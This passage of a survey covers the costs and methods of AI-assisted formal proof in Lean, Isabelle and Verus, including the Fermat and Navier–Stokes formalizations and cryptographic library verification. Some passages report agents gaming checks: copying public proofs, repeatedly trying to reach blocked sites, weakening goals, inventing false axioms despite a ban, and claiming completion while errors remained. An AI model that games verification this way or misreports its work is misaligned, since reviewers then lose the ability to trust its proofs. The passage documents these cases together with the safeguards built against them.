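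Harder theorems still cost more to prove. On a set of 23 theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams, h1 proved 14 with the same model, at $26 each. Xu and colleagues cite an average of $975 per problem for Archon, an agent for research-level mathematics.

Some of the fall in price comes from better tools around the model. Output tokens can cost up to 100 times as much as input that the provider has already stored from an earlier request. AxProverBase writes a complete new proof after every failure, so output made up 89% of its cost when Moalla and colleagues reran it. In h1, which makes small edits and reuses stored input, output made up 34% of the cost, and each problem cost about half as much. Xu and colleagues found a similar saving in Isabelle. Most agents locate errors by line number, and every edit moves the lines below it, so the model needs many requests to find the right lines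 again. Their agent edits the proof as a tree in which each step has its own goal. On problems both agents solved, Amazon's Isabelle agent cost 2.3 to 4.7 times as much as theirs.

### When another attempt is worth paying for

Suppose an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before. The expected cost E of a proof is the cost of one attempt plus, with probability 1 − p, the cost of starting again:

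E = c + (1 − p)E, so E = c/p

On ProofBench, Claude Haiku 5.5 proved 89% of the theorems at an average of $0.17 per attempt, including failures. Dividing $0.17 by 0.89 gives about $0.19 per proof. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proved all of them at $0.56 each, so Haiku appears to cost about a third as much per proof.

This is too optimistic, because 89% is the share of theorems that Haiku proved, and its chance on any particular theorem may be very different. It may have no chance at all on the other eleven, however often it tries. A safer plan is to let Haiku try once and send its failures to Sonnet:

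$0.17 + 0.11 × $0.56 = $0.23

That is 59% cheaper than using Sonnet for everything. The leftover theorems are probably harder than average, but even if Sonnet cost three times as much as usual on them, the average cost would rise only to $0.35.

Repeating a failed attempt can waste money. On one theorem in algebraic geometry, Aleph failed four times with a limit of $75. When Vals AI raised the limit to $500, Aleph found a proof for $113. Moalla and colleagues saw the same pattern on five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One long attempt by h1 succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average of $121 per success, while three attempts by a similar agent reached 75.4% at $191 per success.

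Rögnvaldsson and colleagues turned the decision into a rule. After each failure, their system estimates the probability q that the next attempt will succeed and its cost c, and it continues only if

q − λc > 0

where λ sets how heavily cost counts. Rearranged, the condition is c/q < 1/λ. The left side is the expected cost per proof from the formula above, and 1/λ is the most that a proof is worth to the user. The estimate of q comes from the number of failures so far, how similar the failed proofs are, and how varied the error messages are. If the rule rejects another attempt, the system throws away its current list of lemmas and breaks the theorem up differently. On 85 PutnamBench problems this cut the cost by an average of 28.9% at the same success rate, compared with a fixed number of attempts. The experiment used small models from 2025, and the saving might differ with a model that rarely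 fails.

CoCo-Prover first picks the goals whose prerequisites are in place and runs ordinary proof automation on them, which requires no language model. For the goals that remain, a language model acting as a router chooses whether to write a proof, propose a helper lemma or diagnose why earlier attempts failed, and how much reasoning to use. Among options that look equally likely to succeed, it takes the one with the lowest expected cost for the whole task. Proposing a lemma may cost more than proving one goal directly, but it can lower the total cost if several goals will use the lemma.

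Yao and colleagues compared costs only on problems that both systems had solved, since an agent can look cheap by giving up early or by proving a weakened theorem. They mainly compared CoCo-Prover with Humanize, an agent that has also solved all of PutnamBench. On 157 of the small programs in Clever, with GPT-5.6 Terra as the model, Humanize cost $136.60 and CoCo-Prover $94.40, or $0.87 and $0.60 per problem. This is the paper's headline saving of 30.9%. On a benchmark of algorithms, the saving with the same model was only 1.3%. In a test on 30 problems, removing the router raised CoCo-Prover's cost by 40%. Removing the option to propose lemmas raised it by 42% and lost three of the 30 proofs.

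Researchers disagree about how much of this machinery is necessary. As recently as June 2026, Kung, Song and colleagues wrote in *LEAP* that language models struggled to produce Lean proofs, and they built a framework to help. Moalla and colleagues argue that many such frameworks look good only because their authors compare them with weak simple agents. With the same DeepSeek model, h1, which uses a simple loop, solved 598 PutnamBench problems at $1.08 each, while Goedel-Architect, which assigns the lemmas in a graph to separate agents, solved 597 at $1.47. But h1 works on a single file. CoCo-Prover had its largest advantage on the whole-repository benchmark Vero, where it solved 60.5% of the tasks and ordinary coding agents solved at most 7%. The graph may help when many theorems share lemmas, although the simple loop may well be enough for one theorem.

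### Program proofs and VeriSoftBench

A competition problem uses concepts that Mathlib already contains, and solving it usually takes one clever idea. A program defines its own data types and functions, as `rev` did on a very small scale. Much of a proof about it follows the structure of the code, apart from a few hard steps such as finding an invariant.

*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 theorems from 23 Lean projects on subjects such as compilers, type systems and cryptographic circuits. A prover gets the theorem, the definitions the theorem depends on and the statements of other lemmas in the project, but none of the existing proofs. The average theorem depends, directly or indirectly, on about 38 definitions and lemmas from elsewhere in its project, while a PutnamBench problem depends on none.

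Early in 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score on the full benchmark. It proved 41.0% of the theorems when given exactly the project material that the human proof used, and 34.8% when given the rest of the project too. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained on Lean mathematics, proved about 5%. Gemini proved 38% of the theorems whose chains of definitions were one to three links long, but only 21% of those with seven or more links.

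In May, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Tops Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) reported 94% for Aleph on VeriSoftBench, against 69% for Aristotle. Both scores are for a subset of 100 theorems that Xin and colleagues put together because Aristotle needed particular library versions. The subset is easier than the full benchmark because the prover is also given every lemma stated earlier in the same file, including lemmas that the human proof uses. Gemini solved 65% of the subset with those lemmas and 41% without them. In the example at the start, this would be like giving the prover the statement of `rev_append_one`, which was the hard part to think of.

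Even so, progress on the subset has been fast. By October, Claude Code with Opus 5 had solved all 100 theorems for $135 in total, without special proving tools. The cheapest perfect run, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Forall, cost $62. Lwin did not test the other 400 theorems, and 47 of the 100 come from a single project, so these results don't show that the systems would score as well on the full benchmark.

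The original proofs are also public, and in some of Lwin's early runs, agents found them on the computer or the internet and submitted near copies. Lwin then blocked access to everything except the model provider. In one later test, agents still tried to reach code-hosting sites 425 times while working on 26 of the 86 theorems. Nobody has published the conditions under which Aleph scored 94%, so that figure is hard to compare with Lwin's.

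### What a theorem benchmark leaves out

As in the seL4 tests, the prover starts from a statement that someone else wrote, and even experts make mistakes in such statements. Aleph found that 28 of the 672 statements in PutnamBench did not match the original problems, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28 corrections. Aleph could find these errors because it also had a precise description of each problem in English. Most software has no description that precise.

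Benchmarks only partly test whether a prover can invent invariants and intermediate lemmas. The prover may add helper lemmas, but the project's developers have already chosen the definitions and the larger theorems to prove. Xin and colleagues list planning a proof and proving several theorems together among the skills that VeriSoftBench does not measure. Galois counts five kinds of work in a Lean project: choosing the concepts, expressing them in Lean, breaking up theorems, proving them, and finding out why something failed. Benchmarks mostly measure the proving. In Galois's 2025 trial, Claude Code could help with all five, but the project probably took longer than it would have by hand. The worst mistakes were conceptual errors that Lean did not reject and that the agent then built on.

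Larger projects have since become possible. With GPT-6 Astra, Forall completed a proof that every computation in the calculus of constructions, a logic closely related to Lean's own, eventually stops. The proof has 233 files and about 28,600 lines of Lean, and it passed an independent checker. A person restarted the work from checkpoints and gave strategic advice. Lwin gives no price for the proof.

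## Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes: formalizing long mathematical proofs

Formalizing a mathematical proof means rewriting it in a proof assistant's language with every step filled in. In 2005, Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that this takes about one work-week (40 hours) per page of an undergraduate textbook. *Formal Proof with LLMs* (Kaliszyk, 2026) describes a project in which language models formalized 240 pages of a topology textbook in Isabelle. At a week per page, this would take one person about five years. The models took 19 active days and wrote 78,277 lines.

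A research paper can cite any published result, whereas a textbook develops most of what it needs. To formalize the paper completely, somebody also has to formalize the cited results that no library contains yet. This is why Fermat's Last Theorem was so hard to formalize, even though mathematicians have accepted its proof since the 1990s.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The proof was 129 pages long, and Wiles had spent a year repairing a gap that a reviewer found in an earlier version.

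In September 2026 Anthropic released a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the run lasted from 7 to 17 August. Dozens of Claude agents wrote about 13 million lines of Lean, including the 29,511 theorems that the final result uses. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote no other Lean and no mathematics.

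The agents followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument, which is a proof by contradiction. If the equation had a solution for a prime exponent, the solution would define a curve called the Frey curve. Wiles's method shows that the curve must correspond to a modular form, a function with many symmetries. A theorem by Ribet then shows that it must also correspond to a modular form of a particular, very simple kind, and no such form exists. Mazur's work shows that the curve meets a condition that Ribet's theorem requires. Together these results take up thousands of pages. The agents proved only the special case of each that the argument needs.

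According to Anthropic, several initial attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, an open platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia University.

### How Prove2Me keeps track of goals

Prove2Me stores the statement of a theorem separately from its proof. Take the earlier theorem `rev_rev`, that reversing a list twice gives back the original, which needed the lemma `rev_append_one`. An agent could first post the lemma without a proof:

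```
theorem rev_append_one (ys : List Nat) (x : Nat) :
    rev (ys ++ [x]) = x :: rev ys := by
  sorry
```

`sorry` is a placeholder that makes Lean accept a statement for now. Another file can import the lemma and use it to prove `rev_rev` by the same induction as before.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls a proof that imports other theorems a proof-sketch. The platform checks that the sketch proves exactly the posted statement and contains no `sorry` of its own. For example, it lists `rev_rev`, whose sketch imports `rev_append_one`, as open until somebody proves `rev_append_one`, then marks both as proved. Nobody can edit a posted statement, so a sketch that relies on it stays valid.

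The Fermat proof is a graph of about 30,000 such statements. An agent can look up which ones are still open and choose one to work on without remembering the project's history. It needs only the statements that its own proof imports. In an ordinary Lean project, agents would edit shared files, and each change to a lemma would force Lean to recompile everything that depends on it. Each statement on Prove2Me also has a plain-language description, which agents can search to find results to reuse.

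A false lemma can waste a lot of work in a system like this. In a Prove2Me project on the Sensitivity Conjecture, a theorem about graphs, one agent based a sketch on a lemma that another agent then disproved. The lemma lacked a boundary condition, and the first agent posted a corrected version. During the Fermat run, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, a false lemma still got past one reviewer, who had argued that one case posed no problem. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample.

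Because Prove2Me checks each proof separately, Anthropic later recompiled them all as a single Lean project. Lean's kernel and an independently written kernel both accepted the result.

The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* concludes that the platform was the only thing that changed between failure and success. Anthropic's account only loosely supports this, because it describes a switch during a project, not a controlled comparison. Chen and colleagues write that, in their own results, they cannot separate the effect of the platform from that of newer models.

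### What the Fermat proof cost

The successful run used about six billion output tokens from an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The Next Web prices them at that model's public rate of $50 per million:

6,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $300,000

This comes to about $10 per theorem, close to the $12.60 per goal in the seL4 estimate. The $10 figure leaves out input tokens and, apparently, failed attempts. In the agent h1, output made up 34% of the cost, and the same share here would bring the total to about $880,000. However, Anthropic pays less than the public rate to run its own model.

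Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a human project to formalize the same theorem since 2024, with a five-year grant of £1 million. He wondered whether Anthropic had spent more. On these figures Anthropic probably spent less, though not by a large factor. But the two projects have different goals. Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a modern variant of the proof, planned largely by the mathematician Richard Taylor. For now Buzzard's team aims only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s. People review every change, and the general parts go into Lean's library Mathlib. The opening steps of Claude's proof follow the Imperial plan, and 106 of its files are adapted from that project and a related one.

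Buzzard thinks the formalization adds nothing to mathematics, since he had already put the probability that Wiles's proof is correct at 99.9%. But he was impressed that AI could formalize thousands of pages of literature in 11 days. *FLT*, a post on his blog Xena, points out that Fermat's Last Theorem was the last theorem left on Wiedijk's list of 100 formalization challenges.

Smaller projects can run on ordinary subscriptions. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude plans to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Chen and colleagues report that six agents on two subscriptions, priced at $400, formalized a textbook on bandit algorithms in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines. An earlier project used a swarm of 30,000 agents to formalize a combinatorics textbook in 130,000 lines, at a cost of about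 $100,000. The two prices aren't directly comparable, because the books and the models were different and a flat subscription fee doesn't show how much computing a proof took.

### Navier–Stokes and Cook's calculation

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A famous open question was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and the model GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. The Lean version mattered more here than for Fermat's Last Theorem because mathematicians had not already spent decades checking the proof.

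John D. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, compared those 17 hours with the estimate from 2005. Cook supposed that a page of a research paper takes 20 times as much work as a textbook page:

166 pages × 40 hours × 20 = 132,800 person-hours

This is about 7,800 times as long as 17 hours, so Cook concluded that the cost had fallen by four orders of magnitude.

However, the 17 hours are elapsed time, so they aren't directly comparable with the 132,800 hours of labour. Many agents may have worked in parallel, all using paid computing. A commenter on Cook's post estimates that the computing for the Lean proof cost $1 million to $2 million, or roughly the price of 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. By that estimate, the cost fell about 13-fold.

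The commenter gives no source, and OpenAI has not published a token count for the Lean step. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI executives on a cost in the "millions of dollars", but that covers finding the proof, not formalizing it. The search used about 130 billion output tokens in 88 hours. If the formalization used tokens at the same rate, it needed about 25 billion. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) prices 300 billion GPT-6 Astra tokens at $15 million, or $50 per million tokens, so 25 billion would cost about $1.3 million. The commenter's range is therefore plausible if the Lean step ran about as many agents at once as the search did. If the Lean step needed only as many tokens as the Fermat formalization, it would have cost $300,000. At $100 an hour, Cook's 132,800 hours would cost $13.3 million,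 about 44 times that $300,000.

The multiplier of 20 is also a guess. With a multiplier of 5, the human work would cost $3.3 million, only two or three times the commenter's figure.

Fermat's Last Theorem is a better test because the token count is public. Cook's formula gives 103,200 hours for Wiles's 129 pages, or $10.3 million at $100 an hour. The AI proof cost between $300,000 and $880,000 by the estimates above, so human formalization would cost 12 to 34 times as much. A factor in the tens seems more believable to me than Cook's factor of thousands, though it still depends on the guessed multiplier. The saving in time is far larger, since 103,200 hours is about 50 years of work for one person.

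### Two proofs for $140 each

*Just Type It in Isabelle!* (Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2026) reports costs for much smaller proofs. When Isabelle prints a formula, it leaves out most of the type information for readability, but reading the formula back in should recover the original types. Isabelle's algorithm for deciding what to leave out had no precise specification and no proof, and its implementation had a bug that dropped a type it should have kept.

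A person and an AI agent separately wrote informal proofs that a simplified version of the algorithm is correct. Claude Opus 4.6 then formalized both. The formalization of the human proof has 1,938 lines and cost $139, and that of the AI proof has 2,071 lines and cost $140. Nobody on the team wrote any Isabelle code.

They did have to review the results. In the first formalization of the AI proof, the main theorems held in an abstract setting, but nothing connected them to what the algorithm produces. Isabelle could not detect this because the theorems were true. The agent added the connection after a review, but another mismatch with the paper remained even though reviewers pointed it out repeatedly.

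Human time probably cost more than the tokens. Kappelmann and colleagues report both only for the AI's paper proof, which took $70 of tokens and one day of human review. At seL4's average of $139,000 per person-year, that day would cost about $600.

### How long AI proofs are, and what that costs

The two Isabelle proofs cost about seven cents per line, and the Fermat proof cost about two. Wordiness also lowers the cost per line, so the difference doesn't show that the Fermat proof was more efficient.

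The Fermat proof is wordy. About 2.5 million of its 13 million lines are program-generated boilerplate. Two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to assess the proof. Claude reported that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project, and that one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Without the boilerplate and the copies, roughly 8 million lines would remain, more than three times as many as in all of Mathlib.

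Much of the duplication comes from the agents working in isolation, which made it possible to run many of them in parallel. They could import the 29,511 theorems posted on Prove2Me, but the proofs of those theorems contain about 533,000 more helper lemmas, each available only inside its own file. An agent that needed one of these lemmas elsewhere had to prove it again or copy it.

The results are also hard to reuse outside the project. The versions of Ribet's and Mazur's theorems cover only what Fermat requires, while Mathlib's maintainers want general statements. More than 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, and the published code has no comments. Buzzard, who helps maintain Mathlib, says that it doesn't accept AI reviews and that its reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code. About 3,000 proposed changes are already open. Buzzard also told Anthropic that such AI proofs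 are now robust enough to build on. His claim fits the Fermat proof, whose many layers depend on one another, better than it fits a library meant for other projects. Claude suggested that people write new Mathlib versions of the most useful parts, using the existing files as a reference.

Upkeep is also expensive. When Anthropic moved the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files changed and 5,672 needed individual repair. If each repair cost as much as an average proof, the upgrade would cost about $57,000, almost a fifth of the original $300,000, though most repairs presumably cost less. Compiling the whole project takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores, nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib.

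Some projects try to keep proofs short from the start. Prove2Me instructs agents to search for an existing theorem before they post a new one, and gives them credit when other proofs import their results. A project's leader can list its main lemmas in advance so that agents don't formalize the same lemma in several incompatible ways. These measures avoid duplicate statements on the platform, but they don't apply to the helper lemmas inside the files.

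Other projects clean up the proofs after generating them, or plan to. Ilin directed a team of agents that wrote 10,000 lines in 10 days for about $6,300, and included a step that simplifies proofs and removes redundant code. Meta (2026) has generated 500,000 lines of Lean from 26 textbooks, and lists turning them into a reusable library as future work. Kappelmann and colleagues found that several of Claude's longer proofs could be shortened to a single line. In a later experiment, they asked the agent to import an existing Isabelle library, but it copied 200 lines from the library instead.

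Shortening a proof is a good task for AI, because the kernel can confirm that the new version still proves the same statement. Making a theorem more general is harder to delegate, because it changes the statement and somebody has to judge whether the new one is what other mathematicians will need.

### Why theorems are easier targets than software

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and Mathlib already contained a version to compare it with. The Navier–Stokes statement takes more care to check, because a reader has to confirm that the Lean definitions capture a smooth force, a fluid at rest and finite energy. It is still far shorter than seL4's 4,900-line specification, and it involves no processor or operating system.

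Both projects also started from a complete written proof. Claude could follow an exposition of Wiles's argument, which experts had studied for 30 years, and GPT-6 Astra had the argument that OpenAI's agents had just found. A team verifying a new program usually has no such proof and has to work out the invariants itself. When an invariant turns out to be false, the program or its specification may have to change too, as happened hundreds of times with seL4. The Fermat agents sometimes had to correct a lemma, but the main theorem never changed.

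Most importantly, a theorem stays the same once it is proved. Anyone who only wants to know that it is true can keep the old version of Lean and leave the proof alone, so it hardly matters that 13 million lines are awkward to maintain. But developers keep changing software, and in seL4, one feature that affected less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to re-verify. An AI could do much of that repair more cheaply, but it would have to repeat the work for each new release, and somebody would have to check each time that the specification still described what the program should do.

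## Cryptographic and compression libraries verified at source level

Public standards define what most cryptographic functions should compute, which gives teams verifying cryptographic libraries a good starting point for the specification. The code looks very different from the standards because programmers optimize it for speed and particular processors. In 2026 several teams used language-model provers on such libraries, and one worked on a compression library written in C. These teams reasoned about source code, so their results hold for the compiled program only if the compiler is correct, an assumption that proofs about compiled code do not need.

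The main example is SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library for Windows and Azure Linux. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) proves that 16,680 lines of Rust meet their specifications and never panic (stop with an error). The code includes SHA-3, a standard hash function, and ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys, which should resist attacks by quantum computers. According to Microsoft Research's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, test builds of Windows were running the verified SHA-3 and ML-KEM code in July. However, at least 45% of the verified lines are experimental code that is not yet in SymCrypt.

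### How Aeneas turns Rust into Lean

ML-KEM works with remainders after division by 3,329. Division is slow, so the code finds the remainder with multiplications and a shift. A simplified version in Rust looks like this:

```
fn reduce(x: &mut u64) {
    let q = (*x * 1_290_168) >> 32;
    *x = *x - q * 3329;
}
```

The shift `>> 32` divides by 2^32 and drops the fraction. The constant 1,290,168 is 2^32/3,329 rounded up, so q is the number of times 3,329 goes into x. For x = 5,000, q is 1 and the function changes x to 1,671.

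Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust into Lean and other proof languages, turns this into roughly the following function:

```
def reduce (x : U64) : Result U64 := do
  let product ← x * 1290168#u64
  let q ← product >>> 32#i32
  let multiple ← q * 3329#u64
  x - multiple
```

The Lean function returns a new value instead of changing x. `Result` means the function can fail, since a multiplication may overflow and a subtraction may go below zero. Each `←` passes on the result of a step, or stops the function if the step fails.

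The theorem about `reduce` is that it succeeds and returns the remainder for every x below 6,658. The two-line proof uses one Aeneas tactic to step through the function and another to prove the remaining arithmetic. If a programmer had rounded the constant down to 1,290,167, the function would be wrong for exactly one of the 6,658 permitted inputs, leaving 3,329 unchanged instead of returning 0. A test could easily miss that input, but the proof would fail.

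Rust's ownership rules make this translation possible. While one part of a program holds a mutable reference to some data, no other part can read or change it, so the only effect of `reduce` is the new value of x. In C, another pointer might refer to the same memory, and a proof has to account for this at every write.

Some SymCrypt functions perform hundreds of operations in a row, too many for the automation to handle at once. Ho and colleagues wrote a Lean command that groups these operations into smaller functions after translation, rather than splitting the functions in the Rust source. The command also proves that the regrouped version is equal to the original.

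Aeneas does not support raw pointers or concurrency, so the team modelled some functions by hand. The team also modelled 133 low-level operations, most of them special processor instructions. The trusted base includes these models, the Rust compiler and Aeneas's translation. The theorems do not cover side channels, such as differences in running time that could reveal a key.

### Who wrote the specifications and the proofs

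The specifications, including the trusted descriptions of processor instructions, are 2,827 lines of Lean, about a sixth of the length of the Rust code. They follow the standards line by line where possible so reviewers can compare the two. Experts designed and reviewed the specifications, and agents helped draft them. Lean can run them, and the team tested them on official inputs with known answers.

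For each algorithm, agents then wrote a theorem statement for every Rust function, with preconditions and loop invariants, and left the proofs blank. After a review of the main statements, agents filled in the proofs but could not edit the specifications, assumptions or Rust code without human approval. Models still tried to get proofs accepted by weakening goals or adding unsound assumptions, so Ho and colleagues consider careful human review of the theorem statements essential.

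Unlike the provers in the seL4 tests, the SymCrypt agents had to come up with the intermediate lemmas and invariants themselves.

The work also exposed bugs. One was in code for FrodoKEM, a more conservative alternative to ML-KEM, in a function that compares two arrays. The function should return 255 if the arrays are equal and 0 otherwise. It combines their differences into a number d, which is 0 only if the arrays are equal, then subtracts 1 and shifts the result right. The code shifted by 8 bits instead of 16, so d = 257 gave 256/256 = 1 instead of 0. After a failed check, this mistake could make FrodoKEM return a value that depends on a secret. The proof of SHA-3 exposed another bug, which wrote some output bytes in the wrong place, though SymCrypt's developers had independently found it by testing.

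### A few dollars per line of Rust

The agents generated about 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of proof. Ho and colleagues estimate that verification from scratch costs a few dollars per line of Rust on average, though the cost varies widely between algorithms and models. At $3 per line, the whole codebase would cost about $50,000, or $10 per theorem, about the same as the Fermat proof. seL4's $362 per line also covered the kernel's design, code and new proof tools, while the SymCrypt estimate appears to cover only model usage.

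Verification also takes less human time than it did. At first the team needed about six months to verify one part of ML-KEM. By September 2026, an agent could formalize, implement and verify another algorithm in about a week, with a few days of human review. SymCrypt's eight groups of algorithms average 1,840 lines of Rust, or about $5,500 each at $3 per line. Four days of review at seL4's labour rate would add roughly $2,400, so human labour is still a large part of the cost.

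The team also compared Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on seven hard proofs from ML-KEM, SHA-3 and HKDF, a standard method for deriving keys. Only Opus 5 completed each proof in a single session. It was about 2.8 times as fast as Opus 4.8 and cost about 40% as much, and their proofs were similar in length. These averages include only successful runs and so omit the cost of proofs Opus 4.8 failed to finish, which means the real saving per finished proof was probably larger.

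The human comparison is much rougher because nobody timed a person on the same proofs. Ho and colleagues estimate that each proof would take a person hours and hundreds of lines of Lean. Five hours of work would cost about $375 at seL4's rate. The seven proofs are unusually hard, since the average SymCrypt theorem has only about 25 lines of proof.

### Signal's curve library for $467

Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, verified curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that the messaging app Signal uses. Their system, CryptoProver, runs a coding agent that writes proofs for Verus. People supplied the specifications of the public functions, a trusted library of arithmetic facts and the order in which to prove things. With Claude Fable 5, the agent wrote the intermediate specifications and all the proofs connecting them in 11.4 hours,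 for $466.99. The agent did not change any executable code. For chacha20, an encryption library, CryptoProver with Claude Opus 4.8 found the proofs in 15 minutes for $4.14.

Three people had earlier spent five months verifying curve25519-dalek. Sun and colleagues warn against comparing this directly with the 11.4 hours, because the five months are a calendar period and the 11.4 hours exclude all preparation.

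The $467 also excludes the cost of learning how to run the agent. An early version cost $1,452 to run and reported 97.1% of the work as complete. An audit found that 11 of its proofs rested on axioms the agent had invented, ten of them false, and that five other proofs had broken proofs elsewhere in the library. The prompt prohibited new axioms, but nothing enforced the rule. CryptoProver now rejects any round of work that adds an axiom or changes a fixed specification. When the team gave the same model the same task without these checks or CryptoProver's other tools, the run cost $1,117, and the model reported that it had finished but left seven errors. Each setup ran only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

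The successful proof is about half as long as the human one, but it may not be easier to maintain. In a separate run on the whole library, the agent called the solver for nonlinear arithmetic 409 times, compared with 92 times in the human proof. If a large call like this fails after a code change, the solver may not show which step caused the problem.

### Rewriting code to suit the proof

In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) had to change the code before they could verify it using VST, a Rocq framework for proofs about C programs. liblzma is the compression library in xz-utils, where somebody planted a backdoor in 2024. The backdoor relied on the release and build process, so a proof of memory safety would not have stopped it.

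They proved theorems about 22 decoder functions and five supporting ones. Each theorem assumes that the function's precondition holds and that the functions it calls meet their specifications. Under these assumptions, the function makes no invalid memory access and, if it returns, its result agrees with a mathematical model of the decoder.

Agents wrote the proofs, but a person had to approve every change to a specification. In one case an agent could not finish a proof because the loop invariant allowed a state that the C code can never reach. The agent explained why the state was unreachable and proposed a stronger invariant, but did not apply it. After the person responsible for the specification approved the change, agents had to prove the stronger invariant at nine places in the proof.

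VST does not support `goto`, assignments that copy a whole structure, or a `switch` that jumps into the middle of a loop. The decoder used all three. Its main function, `lzma_decode`, originally used a `goto` to reach a shared block of code that saved the decoder's state before returning. The team replaced the `goto` with a macro that inserts a copy of that block wherever it is needed. Expanding the macro produces 32 copies, and the proof has to show for each one that the function leaves everything in the right state.

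These copies account for about 65% of the expanded function, so the rewrite probably made the proof much longer. The proof of `lzma_decode` has 183,268 lines for 338 lines of C, a proof-to-code ratio of 542. About 42% of the lines in its extracted subproofs are in blocks that appear word for word in more than one subproof.

The theorems apply to the rewritten code but not yet to the liblzma that people install, because nobody has proved that the two behave the same way. The precondition of `lzma_decode` also excludes one legal call with empty input. Verification showed that this call causes undefined behaviour by adding zero to a null pointer. The team did not prove that the decoder always finishes, and it left compression and the parsing of .xz files out of scope.

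The work on `lzma_decode` took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days. Shlyakhtun and colleagues do not report its cost or the human hours. At two cents per line of proof, the rate for Fermat, the proof would cost about $3,700, or $11 per line of C. At SymCrypt's rate of roughly 40 cents per line of proof, it would cost $73,000, or $217 per line of C. The true cost could lie outside this range, but even $11 per line would be more than SymCrypt's estimate.

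In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents translate functions of the main Python interpreter from C into Lean. Agents tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. The theorems are about the translations, so a bug in the C code could go undetected if the translation differed from the code in a way the tests did not reveal. Even so, the project produced 418 bug reports.

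SymCrypt needed no separate rewrite for its proof, partly because Microsoft was already moving it from C to Rust. Microsoft Research announced the move in *Rewriting SymCrypt in Rust to modernize Microsoft’s cryptographic library* (2025) and lists formal verification among the benefits. The important difference from liblzma is that Microsoft ships the rewritten code, so no gap remains between the verified version and the shipped one.

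### Harmonic's faster big-number library

A proof can also make it safer to rewrite code for speed. EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026) reports that Harmonic extended its prover Aristotle to C programs and hardware designs in late October 2026. According to Harmonic's *Aristotle*, a conventional compiler translates the C code into Lean, and AI then searches for proofs that Lean checks. Aristotle reports each property as proved, refuted with a counterexample the user can run, or unresolved.

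Harmonic's example for C is LibTomMath, a library for arithmetic on integers too large for a processor to handle directly. Harmonic reports a version that is 31–38% faster and "proved against the same spec". Fonseca writes in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Aristotle also fixed bugs in the library. If the specification only rules out memory errors, the faster version could still calculate the wrong number. Users can also describe a property in plain English and let the AI write the theorem.

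*The s2n-bignum library of formally verified ECC software* (Harrison, 2024) presents an Amazon library of hand-optimized big-number functions, each with a proof. AI allows wider use of this approach. In November 2026, Verified Garbage (2026) released an experimental cryptographic library that language models wrote in assembly for six kinds of processor. Unlike SymCrypt's proofs, its proofs also cover running time.

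### What drives the cost per line

The programming language greatly affects the length of a proof. `lzma2_decode`, a liblzma function without the 32 copied blocks, still needed 58 lines of proof per line of C, while SymCrypt averaged 7.5 per line of Rust. VST requires a proof to track the memory a function uses, whereas Rust's ownership rules handle much of this tracking.

Existing automation explains part of the same gap. Aeneas provides 29,000 lines of Lean commands, tactics and libraries. As with the AI estimate for seL4, the price per line does not include the work of building these tools.

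A good specification saves work before the proof begins. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) could use ready-made libraries of cryptographic specifications. The liblzma team had to build its own model of the decoder and corrected it six times after comparing it with the running program. Formal specifications based on public standards can also contain errors. Symbolic Software (2026) reported two in the ML-KEM specification of libcrux, another verified cryptographic library.

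SymCrypt also shows how much a new algorithm benefits from earlier proofs:

| Algorithms | Lines of Rust | Lines of proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrodoKEM | 1,337 | 15,532 | 11.6 |
| ML-KEM | 2,349 | 25,389 | 10.8 |
| ML-DSA | 3,352 | 35,006 | 10.4 |
| AES and AES-GCM | 3,194 | 21,815 | 6.8 |
| SHA-3 | 1,741 | 10,823 | 6.2 |
| HPKE | 1,082 | 6,116 | 5.7 |
| SHA-2 | 1,297 | 6,297 | 4.9 |
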